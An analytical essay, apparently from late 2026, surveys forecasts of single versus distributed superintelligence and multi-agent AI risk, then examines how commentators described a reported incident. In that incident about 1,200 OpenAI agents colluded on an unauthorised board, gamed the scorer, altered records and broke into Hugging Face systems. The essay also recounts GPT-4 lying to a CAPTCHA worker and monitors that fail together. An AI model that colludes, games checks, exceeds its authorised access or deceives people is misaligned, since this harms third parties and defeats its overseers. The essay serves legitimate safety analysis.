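In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about the single-machine forecast for several weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a small team might write a program that could improve its own design, and that its abilities might then grow too fast for anyone else to catch up. One of his comparisons was to Enrico Fermi's first nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies down if each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 more but keeps growing if it leads to 1.0006. Similarly, if each improvement a program makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 more, one improvement produces about 1,700 in all before the process stops. If the average is slightly above 1, the process continues until some resource runs out.

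Hanson agreed that growth might become extremely fast. He pointed out that it had sped up greatly twice before, with farming and with industry, and that a third change of the same size could make the world economy double within weeks or months instead of about every 15 years. But he doubted that one project would capture most of the gains. No single group of early farmers took over the world, and other countries soon copied Britain's factories. He thought ability consists mostly of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which firms copy from one another or buy, so a laboratory that made everything itself would fall behind those that traded.

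This put him between the two camps. Like Heylighen, he expected superhuman abilities to be spread over many participants, but he did not expect them to add up to one benevolent system. They would compete, and people would rely on law and property to protect themselves. In his 2012 commentary on Chalmers, he compared the conflict between people and machines to the one between old and young, in which older generations pay younger ones, under contract, to stay loyal. Chalmers objected that people might have too little to offer much more powerful machines, and that such machines might have no reason to respect human law. The young, by contrast, put up with pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Chalmers suggested that a better comparison might be what happened to indigenous peoples when stronger societies invaded.

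In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also considered whether the internet might wake up, and he accepted that superintelligence could be collective, with many lesser minds working together well enough to far outperform anything that exists now. But he feared that one system or project might gain a decisive advantage and form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top.

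Whether one laboratory pulls far ahead depends on how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of another. If the transition takes a week, the leader finishes almost six months before its rival starts. If it takes ten years, the leader is only about a twentieth of the way through when its rival starts, and may never pull far ahead.

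Bostrom did not think a world with many AI systems would be safe either. Cheap digital workers, copied by the million, could push wages below what people need to live on, and one power might still take over later. He added that the members of a collective could eventually become a single mind if they grew increasingly integrated. Distributed and single intelligence are therefore two ends of a scale, and a system might move along it.

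### Safety in numbers

In a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that borrowed its title, Goertzel (2015) defended the distributed side. Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal. Goertzel replied that many things are possible in principle, but what matters is which minds people are likely to create, and those will start from systems that people built and taught. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a future AI as a random draw from all possible minds. It is less reassuring about safety because, as Goertzel conceded, a system can learn the wrong lessons from people. For example, the models that tried blackmail in Anthropic's tests had learned from human writing.

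He also doubted that superintelligent systems would cling to their own survival. He argued that if several were competing, the winners would probably be those willing to build successors quite unlike themselves. He may be right, but people would then share the world with the winners, and the competition would not select for kindness to people.

Goertzel's strongest objection was political. Bostrom had considered a tightly controlled international project whose scientists might have to live in isolation. Goertzel thought this unrealistic and elitist, and quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called it "the highway to tyranny" and asked who would control the chosen few. Even if a single AI obeyed its makers perfectly, everyone else would still depend on them. Goertzel preferred open-source development, in which anyone may read and change the code. He thought this would produce several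 balanced systems in different places, and guessed that they would ward off disasters better than one project.

Goertzel's position is in tension with his 2012 proposal for an "AI Nanny" that would watch the world and stop anyone from building more powerful machines too soon. Chalmers pointed out that a well-behaved guardian is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same ability, so somebody would probably have built something more capable by the time it was ready.

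People who are part of a global brain might lose influence even if nobody attacks them. Hugo de Garis, a researcher whom Goertzel quotes, argued that such a hybrid must either hold back its machines to match its people or become almost wholly non-human, with the machines doing nearly all the thinking. Goertzel answered that people have not made ants obsolete. That is true, but ants have no say in human decisions that affect them, such as where to build roads.

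Chalmers's 2010 paper contains the basic argument for safety in numbers. Suppose an AI more intelligent than people aims to build ever more powerful successors. If it is the first such AI, little may stop it, but if others already exist, they may hold it in check. This assumes that the others would choose to, and that they could not do better by making a deal with it.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, proposed a way to design such assurance into AI systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected companies to automate AI research one task at a time and to sell a growing range of services, such as translation or circuit design. Each service would do a limited job with limited resources and then stop. If a customer needed something new, other services would develop it. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could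 do, yet none of them would need a long-term goal. Drexler thought people could also use AI systems to check one another if they trained the systems differently and limited the contact between them.

Customer demand is a problem for this scheme. A shopkeeper who has to instruct a bookkeeping service every month would probably pay more for a program that keeps the books and chases late payers without being asked. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that programs that act for themselves would outcompete those that only answer questions. In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky attacked the idea that systems could check one another. He wrote that sufficiently advanced systems could work out one another's intentions by reasoning about one another's code, and reach agreements that people could not take part in. If he is right, Drexler's precautions would work only up to some unknown level of ability.

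### Schneider's global brain

Schneider took over the optimists' picture of a global brain and turned it into a warning. She complains that older versions tended to be utopian because their proponents had not foreseen misaligned AI, cyberattacks or social media bubbles. (Heylighen's psychological parasites come fairly close to the last of these.) Her argument has four premises:

1. AI continues to get smarter until there is at least one "hyperintelligent" system, which may be a savant system or a superintelligence.
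2. At least one such system is a global brain. It has a worldwide presence on the internet, adapts as a whole, and includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines.
3. People become "dynamical nodes" in it, meaning that they both send it information and receive feedback from it.
4. If all this is so, these people are part of a global brain.

She concludes that people who are "wired in" become part of a global brain. A phone is enough to wire somebody in, without a brain implant. She does not claim that the whole internet will be one intelligence or that a global brain would be conscious, two ideas that older writers cared about.

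Her definition allows two kinds of global brain. An organisation controls the "leashed in" kind, while the autonomous kind makes its own decisions and sets its own goals, which may differ from what its owners intended. A system can also be a mixture, with a company usually in control of parts that sometimes act on their own.

Schneider regards the first premise as already true, because she counts today's language models as savant systems. GPT-4 scored in the 99th percentile on the verbal section of the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, yet models of its kind still invent facts. Few people would deny that their abilities are uneven, so the premise accounts for little of the alarm.

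The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and Schneider admits that she cannot tell whether it is true. If the premise requires only a system its owners control, Google comes close. Its search engine, email, maps and translation share data and models, work together, and serve one company's goals. But then "global brain" is another name for a very large company with good software, and the remedies are familiar ones such as competition and privacy law. If the premise means an autonomous system, it is frightening but needs evidence of a goal that none of the owners chose. The argument seems plausible because of the first kind of system and alarming because of the second. Schneider could answer that a controlled system may become autonomous as parts with conflicting aims interact. That is possible, but the four premises do not establish it.

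The third premise is true of billions of people. A camera that films a beach only sends information, whereas someone scrolling through videos affects what the program shows next, and the program affects what that person thinks and feels. But mutual influence is common. A supermarket's ordering program and the store's regular shoppers adjust to each other, and nobody would call the shoppers part of the supermarket.

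This also affects the fourth premise. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a notebook or phone can be part of a person's mind, and Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have objected that something can affect a person's thinking without being part of it. Schneider suspects that using a laptop does not extend the mind, but she still counts the user as a node, because her definition includes anything that supplies input to the system or computes something for it. On that definition the fourth premise can hardly be false, and the conclusion is only that people and a very large system influence each other.

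The best part of Schneider's paper is what she calls the megasystem control problem, which does not depend on the argument. A company can test its own chatbot, release it cautiously and retrain it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter in February 2023 that it wanted to spread misinformation, and tried to break up his marriage, Microsoft could act because it owned the product. But nobody has authority over what emerges when several companies' systems interact. Schneider compares testing each system separately to studying one bird to explain a flock.

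The boundary of such a system may also be unknown. One weather app can send its users' locations to an advertising network, a traffic service and a government agency, and each may combine them with other data in ways the others never see. An inspector who cannot draw the boundary does not know what to test or whom to order to stop. This also counts against Schneider's own forecast, because it is hard to show that a system has goals without saying what belongs to it. The test of collective agency that Jørgensen and colleagues proposed, for example, starts from a known list of members.

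### A patchwork of agents

Recent research has shifted from planetary brains to groups of AI agents, which companies already sell. In February 2025 Lewis Hammond and more than forty colleagues published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which sorts failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but get in one another's way. In conflict, their goals differ and they fail to cooperate. In collusion, they cooperate when people do not want them to.

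Having many agents does not ensure safety, because even well-meaning agents can fail as a group. In one of the report's experiments, language models that had learned different countries' rules for making way for an emergency vehicle blocked its path far more often than models without that training. Systems that are supposed to check one another may also cooperate instead. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted it. The programs did not need to be sophisticated or communicate with each other to deprive customers of the benefits of competition.

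Tomašev, Franklin and other Google DeepMind researchers argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. For example, to produce a financial report, one agent splits up the job, another finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, and another analyses them. Together they can produce a report that none could produce alone. Businesses have reason to build such groups because using the most powerful model for work that a cheaper, specialised agent can do wastes money. Shared standards that let agents find and call on one another make such groups easier to build.

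On this account, there may be no clear moment when general intelligence arrives. Skills could accumulate slowly, or a better program for handing out tasks could suddenly combine existing abilities. People might not notice, because safety tests mostly examine one model at a time.

Testing every combination is unrealistic, because ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and thirty can form over a billion. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for signs instead, such as a stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information and routinely solve problems none of them could solve alone. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes a separation of powers for economies of AI agents, acknowledges that its design monitors single agents and pairs but cannot yet detect such clusters. It also acknowledges that a group may break the design's rules even if each agent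 follows them.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: the rules of the market in which agents trade, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. These layers work best together if they have different weaknesses. If each misses one dangerous event in ten and they fail independently, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four, but if they all miss the same events, as many as one in ten can get through. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that agents may be copies of one model, since copies should have fewer conflicting aims. But copies used as monitors would also tend to miss the same things, and they might find it easier to collude.

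Safeguards at the market layer include keeping agents away from the open internet and real financial systems, and having people approve their outputs. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) explains that this is hard to arrange because the openness of such an economy depends on everyone's choices, and no single firm or government controls it. A travel company that isolates its agents will lose customers to one whose agents can book the flight.

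People can also be part of a patchwork. If a network of agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as general AI in a weaker sense. Schneider mentions a small precedent from before GPT-4's release, when evaluators had the model try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. With researchers operating the browser for it, the model hired a human worker. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment. Heylighen had expected the network to stay on people's side because they were part of it, but this worker helped the program under a false impression.

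In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider groups of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with larger systems, new methods, and AI that improves AI. They expect some groups to work like markets and others like automated companies. Human companies need layers of management because nobody can talk to everyone. If each manager handles seven people, an organisation with about 2,800 people below its head needs four layers. An AI in charge could in principle talk to all 2,800 directly. Such a company would be distributed across thousands of members, but a single program would make the decisions, so an outsider could learn almost nothing from the number of members about how easy the company was to control.

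### The forecasts in late 2026

Some of these predictions concern systems that do not yet exist, but events have already tested others.

| Forecast | Position in late 2026 | Where the comparison misled |
|---|---|---|
| Only a network of people and machines can become superhuman | Single models prove theorems that nobody had proved | A vat is either sealed or open, but text gives second-hand contact with the world |
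| A small project suddenly leaves the rest behind | The leaders are large companies and none has run away | A reactor already holds its uranium, but AI research needs new chips and experiments |
| Growth speeds up across many competing firms | Many firms compete, but the world economy still takes decades to double | Old and young depend on the same laws, and machines may not |
| Limited services make general agents unnecessary | There are many services, but a few general models run much of the work, increasingly as agents | An agency's translators rarely take on its accounts as well |
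| Several systems keep one another in check | There are several systems, but little evidence about the checking | A balance of power assumes that rivals stay rivals |
| A worldwide system acquires its own goals | Nobody has shown that one exists | A brain has an edge, and these networks may not |

Of Heylighen's claims, the one he argued hardest has held up worst. Genewein and colleagues list, among other achievements, a proof that the equations for a fluid under an outside force can break down in finite time, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checkable proofs. In *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model behind the batch had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model had no body, and no worldwide network of people worked through the problems with it.

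Heylighen's premise that a mind needs contact with the world has held up better than his conclusion. The premise has exceptions. A model can learn about the world from people who have bodies, much as somebody can learn a good deal about sailing from books, and in mathematics a machine can check its answer without leaving the computer. In other fields, Genewein and colleagues expect an "Embodied Bottleneck", because an AI can propose a drug in seconds but the cells in the dish still grow at their own speed. They also think it highly improbable that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity, which is close to what Heylighen believed about isolated minds. But the need for experiments would slow a single AI with a laboratory just as much as a global brain.

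The small team Yudkowsky described has not appeared. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, which requires the resources of very large companies or their backers. The results they list come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others. But algorithms have also improved. They estimate that each year hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5, spending grows by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms, which Yudkowsky emphasised, rises by 3, for a combined factor of roughly 11.

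Nobody has measured whether one AI improvement leads on average to more than one other, so the most important part of his reactor comparison is unresolved. AI already speeds up some AI research. Genewein and colleagues say the automation of that research has only just begun, and they call for ways to predict the curve from early data. If the average turns out to be well above 1, Bostrom's arithmetic about leads will matter again, and so will Hanson's doubt that anyone could keep the gains to themselves.

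Hanson has been the most accurate so far about who would have the technology, since firms copy one another's methods, hire one another's staff and sell access to their models. He relies on law and contract to protect people, but that protection has not really been tested, because no AI system can yet ignore a court on its own.

Schneider gave her forecast five to ten years from January 2025, so it is too early to call it wrong. Leashed systems of the kind she describes exist, and autonomous ones remain possible.

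The "paranoid fantasy" Heylighen attacked, in which a sealed AI talks its way out, was partly wrong about what people would do. Companies connected their models to the web, email and software tools within months of launch because customers found them more useful that way. Bing's chatbot and the CAPTCHA episode show that a program can try to manipulate people through text alone. They do not show that a truly isolated program could do the same, and hardly anybody is running one.

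Heylighen's warnings have held up better than his hopes for a new Eden. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Heylighen had hoped that products like CrowdStrike's would serve as the network's immune system. The company withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, one at a time.

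## How a group of AI agents that acted together was described in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on a hard cybersecurity exercise that each was supposed to do alone. Over one week, about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to break into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The figures for the board and the attack come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises what two AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and METR, found in the records.

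Journalists, psychologists and programmers soon described the group with the old comparisons and several new ones. The table lists what each description leads readers to assume, whether or not the person using it meant all of that.

| Description | Shared goal | Leadership | Who answers for the harm | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive mind | One, held by every agent | One mind in many bodies | The collective | Shut down the whole |
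| Swarm | None that anyone holds | None | Whoever released it | Change its surroundings |
| Civilisation | A cause that passes to later generations | Rulers and heirs | The rulers | Destroy what the next generation would inherit |
| Tribe | The good of the group, kept up by norms | Members with prestige | The group | Change its norms |
| Society of mind | Belongs to the whole and to no part | None | Unclear, since no part understands the whole | Test the parts together |
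| Bee colony | The colony's welfare | None, since the queen gives no orders | The keeper | Test the colony, and house it well |
| Ordinary security failure | None beyond each agent's own score | None that matters | OpenAI | Better security and legal liability |

### A hive mind or a swarm

Webb Wright wrote in Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack* that the agents had stopped pursuing separate goals and formed "a hive mind". There is some evidence that they shared a purpose, since agents took assignments from one another and some risked failing their own task to get information that others could use. Alex Mallen, a Redwood researcher who took no part in the investigation, told Wright that he would not have expected such altruism from agents a year earlier.

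The agents gave several reasons for joining the attack. According to Greenblatt, they most often wanted to learn how the exercise's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others wanted the answer to their own task, or credentials and infrastructure that the group could share. Students who steal an exam paper together share a purpose in this way, though each cares mostly about their own mark. About 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack, though some may have finished before it began, and OpenAI reported that a few refused to take part in the misconduct.

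If the group were a hive with one will, its members would not refuse. Wright also compared the group to a parliament, which does not fit the idea of a single mind. The article put the number of notes on the board in the billions, far above the investigators' count.

The agents' words for themselves included "swarm" and "collective". Strictly, a swarm is made up of simple units, and none of the agents was simple. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, at first took "swarm" in a more ordinary sense. In many commercial products, one program splits up a job and hands the pieces to other copies of itself, mainly because a model works better with short instructions than with a long, cluttered record. On 1 September he corrected himself, explaining that OpenAI had launched many hundreds of separate programs and that nobody had set them up as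 a team. He added that the model had reportedly been tuned towards cooperation, which makes the messages less surprising.

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, use "swarm" for any population of agents whose joint behaviour cannot be predicted by aligning each agent separately. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and return with a catch, so fewer will turn back next time. The boats have no common goal, and nobody gives orders. Bariach and Law therefore want people to shape the rules and incentives that agents face, as well as the agents themselves.

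Most of the OpenAI agents were copies of one model, and they helped one another rather than competing for fish. The advice about surroundings still applies to them, because the exercise's builders estimated that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible, and an agent could succeed at those only by cheating.

### Tribes and civilisations

In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026), the psychologist Michael Morris thinks "swarm" understates what happened. Members of a swarm only follow their neighbours, he argues, so a few false ones can lead the rest astray. In a tribe, people copy their peers, admire and imitate prestigious members, and keep up institutions that outlast any one of them. Morris sees all of this in the records. The agents adopted shared commands such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, made sacrifices for the group, and created identity badges when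 impersonators appeared.

There is good evidence that the agents had norms. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes a case in which one agent proposed emailing a real person, another vetoed this as "social engineering", and the first agent dropped the idea. It changed its plan because of a rule that nobody at OpenAI had written. If the group was a tribe, a few respected members with better norms might have improved its conduct. Someone who thought of the group as a leaderless swarm would not look for respected members.

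Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Morris interprets the agents' attempts to alter their records as concern for their reputation, like that of a community rewriting its history. Greenblatt reports that they were mainly trying to get past the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Morris also finds it significant that the group's habits appeared in the same order as in human evolution, only much faster. But the agents had already read about the norms and institutions that Stone Age people had to invent.

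The most widely read account, *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), describes the events as the rise and fall of three secret civilisations between May and July. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 opened the second civilisation's main message board, and Patel compares the agent to Philip of Macedon. As its computing budget ran down, it passed its work to PHASEONE[big], which had a larger budget and which Patel compares to Alexander the Great.

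The word "civilisation" implies above all that something passes from one generation to the next. This happened within the second group, where later agents used the notes and conventions of agents that had stopped running. It is less clear that anything passed from the first group to the second, because OpenAI had erased the first message board in early July without realising what it was. Patel himself explains that the model began leaving such messages while it was still in training, and that training rewarded the habit because agents that got help scored higher. The habit probably survived in the model's weights, more like an instinct than a tradition. If so, erasing a message board does little good, but retraining the model might fix the problem.

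The neuroscientist Anil Seth criticized Patel's language, and *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the core of his argument. Seth objects that agents do not get excited, live through a week of frustration, or die. He thinks such words distract people from OpenAI's lax testing, mislead them about why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights. *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026) reported the dispute two days after the article about the hive mind and noted that some would call Patel's liberties fanciful.

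Seth is right that nothing in the records shows feeling, but he goes too far in denying that agents want things or work things out. Within hours of the board's opening, the agents had found a way to get the right answer to any task, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. They kept working for days because they had wrongly concluded that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. Anyone predicting what they would do next needed to know about that mistake. A goal and a false belief best explain their behaviour, and having these is enough to make them agents, whether or not they felt anything.

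*Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (Goedecke, 2026) makes a similar case for human comparisons in general. People say that Amazon "wants" something without supposing that the company has feelings, and this helps them predict what it will do. Goedecke argues that expecting agents to behave roughly like people explains the cooperation, the hierarchy, the sacrifices and the refusals without a new theory for each. However, he drew up this list after the event, and people also compete with and inform on one another. Among 1,200 human conspirators, somebody would probably have talked, but according to Axios only a handful of the 1,200 agents even considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

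### Minds made of parts

*Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (2026), by the science writer Anil Ananthaswamy, begins with the theory of the individual mind that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky set out in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Minsky argued that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which thinks, and that intelligence appears when they combine in the right way. Ananthaswamy says he is not equating this with the OpenAI agents, and he is right not to, because each agent could already reason on its own. Minsky insisted on mindless parts because a theory that builds minds out of smaller minds explains nothing.

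Ananthaswamy draws on Minsky and on insects to suggest that a group can do things far beyond its members. Some African termites, for example, are a few millimetres long but build nests six or seven metres high. He also cites a mathematical result that simple agents, such as bees following simple rules, can be equivalent to one larger agent learning in many places at once. That result is about simple agents, so it does not show that the OpenAI group was a single learner. METR provided more direct evidence when it judged that the group reached some results that similar agents working separately probably would not have reached.

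In *AI Colonies Are Coming*, Giansiracusa (2026) draws the same lesson from bees and argues that what matters is what a colony of models can accomplish together. Both comparisons point towards testing groups of agents as well as single ones, but neither helps much with goals. Scout bees inspect a site before they dance for it, whereas some agents took what others were doing as a reason to do the same. One noted that breaking into outside systems was beyond its assignment, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

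### An ordinary security failure

Some security specialists thought all these descriptions were too grand. The writer Venkatesh Rao, in an AI-assisted essay in his newsletter, Contraptions, described the two extremes of opinion. Some people saw the birth of a machine civilisation, and others saw badly isolated software and an irresponsible test. Rao cites the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who argued that nobody can judge an attacker's skill without knowing how good the defences were. OpenAI had run unusually persistent agents with reduced safeguards and had not monitored them properly. In her view, words like "rogue" hide the difference between a machine with its own aims and a machine with badly specified aims in an insecure environment.

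On this view there was no leader worth finding, and OpenAI is responsible. Newport agrees and wants strict legal liability for any damage such systems do. He also wants companies to stop running them unsupervised for long periods and to put a person in the conversation instead. Mallen, who thinks AI is becoming "more like a second intelligent species", also told Gizmodo that the main lesson was that people had failed to control it.

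Rao accepts much of this but thinks the sceptics stop too early. An ant trail is made of ordinary chemicals, but it is still more than a chemical spill. He separates three things that people tend to confuse. The agents clearly planned for themselves and to some degree organised themselves, but nobody has shown that they invented a final goal of their own. Each was still trying to pass the exercise it had been given.

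He also proposes an experiment that could settle part of the dispute. OpenAI could fix its security, then give many agents a safe shared place to write and difficult separate tasks. If the agents organised themselves again, poor security would explain how they got out but not their organisation. If they did not, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. Better security could prevent another break-in whichever side was right, so a year without one would not settle the question.

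### What the agents called themselves

Unlike ants, the agents described their own group in words, but their messages may be less direct evidence than they seem, because the models were trained on human writing full of swarms, collectives and machines that band together. Newport cites research in which models trained without science fiction about rebellious AI were less likely to talk that way. He also points out that a model's written reasoning may be a plausible story that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

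When agents call themselves a "swarm", how strongly this suggests that they are one depends on how often unconnected agents would use the word too. Stories in the training data weaken the evidence because they make unconnected agents more likely to use the word. If agents acting as a swarm would use it nine times out of ten, and unconnected agents that had found a message board would use it eight times out of ten, someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should raise the chance of a swarm only from 50% to 53%. If unconnected agents would use the word only one time in ten, the chance would rise to 90%.

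The words could still affect what the agents did. Rao describes an agent that recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. Rao suggests changing only an agent's account of its situation to see whether its actions change. Researchers could also remove the social words from the messages and keep the facts. If the agents stopped making sacrifices when nobody mentioned a "collective", the word would have been part of the cause, even though they had learned it from people.

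The investigators had about 1,300 long transcripts and little time, so they used AI models to read most of them. They found that these models often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR worried that this had favoured anecdotes that made the agents seem more impressive or better coordinated than they were.

### Leaders and blame

In *The Hermon Moment*, the philosopher Alexei Grinbaum (2026) studied how newspapers and websites turned the records into stories. He found a series of small substitutions: many agents became a swarm, temporary coordinators became leaders, costly experiments became sacrifices, and a mixture of local reasons became a common cause. Readers need some shortening, since nobody can read 70,000 messages, but the result presents the collective as a character who wants and decides things.

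Grinbaum's title comes from an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels plan a forbidden descent to earth. Their leader, Shemihazah, fears the others will back out and leave him to be punished alone, so they all swear an oath on Mount Hermon. Grinbaum found no such oath in the agents' records. The group formed through thousands of small acts, such as copying a label or answering a request, and he expects people to later remember one of them as the founding moment.

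Shemihazah's fear also fits PHASEONE[big], which assigned many tasks and is the obvious agent to blame. But METR found that this agent, which Patel compared to Alexander, was not the main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face that made the story famous. The agents that received its assignments often passed them on. Anyone who expected the group to collapse without PHASEONE[big] would also have been wrong, because other coordinators had already emerged.

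When other agents asked one agent to take a risk, it wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and went through with it after being reminded of its promise. The group's expectations had become a reason for its members to act, although some disobeyed. Grinbaum calls this less than the agency of a corporation but more than a coincidence, which would put the group somewhere between separate agents and a collective agent.

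The group of agents had too little structure to be held responsible. Its members changed, and it had no fixed way of making decisions, no assets and no officers. After the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, by contrast, there was a company that a court could have punished. Grinbaum warns that calling the group a "rogue AI collective" invites people to blame it and to give less scrutiny to those who designed, deployed and supervised the agents. This is a good reason to be wary of the hive mind and tribe metaphors in particular, since both suggest that guilt belongs to the group. It is still reasonable to say that the group influenced its members, and OpenAI needs to know this to prevent a repetition.

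### A team that behaved like a committee

Controlled experiments can show how the same agents would have behaved alone, which records of a single event cannot. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks and found that the teams got more done but behaved less ethically. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then looked for the reason.

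In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. With 28 septic patients, catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to either miss more cases than allowed or overspend.

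Srinivasan and colleagues had either one agent or a team of nine copies of the same Claude model write a program to catch sepsis cases. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers who each wrote one part. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's did, by 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one with Sonnet 4.6. In another task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Tests of one agent, or of one team on one task, would not have predicted these results.

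The researchers then had another model read the transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing cases, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Averaged across the models, the single agent scored 24 points better than the team, but only about four points better after the researchers allowed for those three behaviours. They call the cause diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. The evidence was weaker for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

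The program put patients' lives at risk although none of the nine agents meant to harm them. Each agent wrote its own part competently, but none took charge of the result. Committees often fail this way, but neither kind of hive would lead anyone to expect it. If the agents had shared one will, each would have cared about the whole program. If they had been a swarm that needed only better signals, a group chat should have helped, but it did so only unevenly, and having the agents review one another's work was no more reliable. The best remedy would also suit a committee. The manager wrote down what a safe system had to do, and one agent was given the job of making sure the program did it, with permission to change any agent's part.

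The same pattern appears in the Hugging Face records. The agents broke into another company but treated reporting a problem as someone else's job. Gizmodo quotes one that considered whether to report some exposed credentials and decided, "That's not my task."

A safety lead might not have helped with the group of 1,200 agents. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, in small teams that people had set up and given a purpose. The 1,200 agents had found one another without permission. They already had coordinators who could assign work and members who could veto it, and they used these roles mostly to cheat.

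## Whether the metaphors changed what people expected

Grinbaum's objection to the phrase "rogue AI collective" assumes that word choice can change whom people blame. Psychologists have tested whether metaphors have this kind of effect, but mostly on topics other than machines, especially crime.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. One version described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood. The other described it as a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. Both gave the same figures, including a rise from 330 murders a year to more than 500. The researchers then asked what Addison should do. Of the students who had read about a beast, 74% suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher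 penalties, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus. The others suggested social reforms, such as better schools. Only 15 students thought the metaphor had influenced them most, and the great majority pointed to the statistics.

Four online experiments followed, in which a single word carried the metaphor.

| Where the metaphor appeared | What the researchers counted | Beast | Virus |
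|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout the report (the students) | Suggested enforcement | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | Suggested enforcement | 71% | 54% |
| One word before the report, none in it | Suggested enforcement | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence | Chose to look into police or prisons | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence | Chose to look into police or prisons | 31% | 36% |

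The metaphor had an effect only when it came at the start of the report, which suggests that it affected how people understood the rest. A later sentence mentions that the city's "defense systems have weakened". Readers given the beast metaphor may take this to mean too few police, while those given the virus metaphor may think of poverty. The gap between the two groups was 17 or 18 points, about twice the gap between Republicans and everyone else.

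Thibodeau and Boroditsky noticed that the illness metaphor comes in two forms. Crime can be described as a cancer growing inside the city, which makes the city a single organism, or as an infection passing between separate people. The two forms suggest different remedies, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky did not try to separate them in their experiments.

### The effect shrinks

None of these experiments included a neutral word for comparison, so it was hard to tell whether the beast metaphor had pushed people towards enforcement or the virus metaphor had pushed them away from it. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) added a third version that called crime a "problem". It reported four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. Each participant ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of the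 top two involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 Americans, the average count was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the "problem" version.

Reading the crime report changed people's minds. In the second experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before the report to 1.15 after it, with no reliable difference between the three words.

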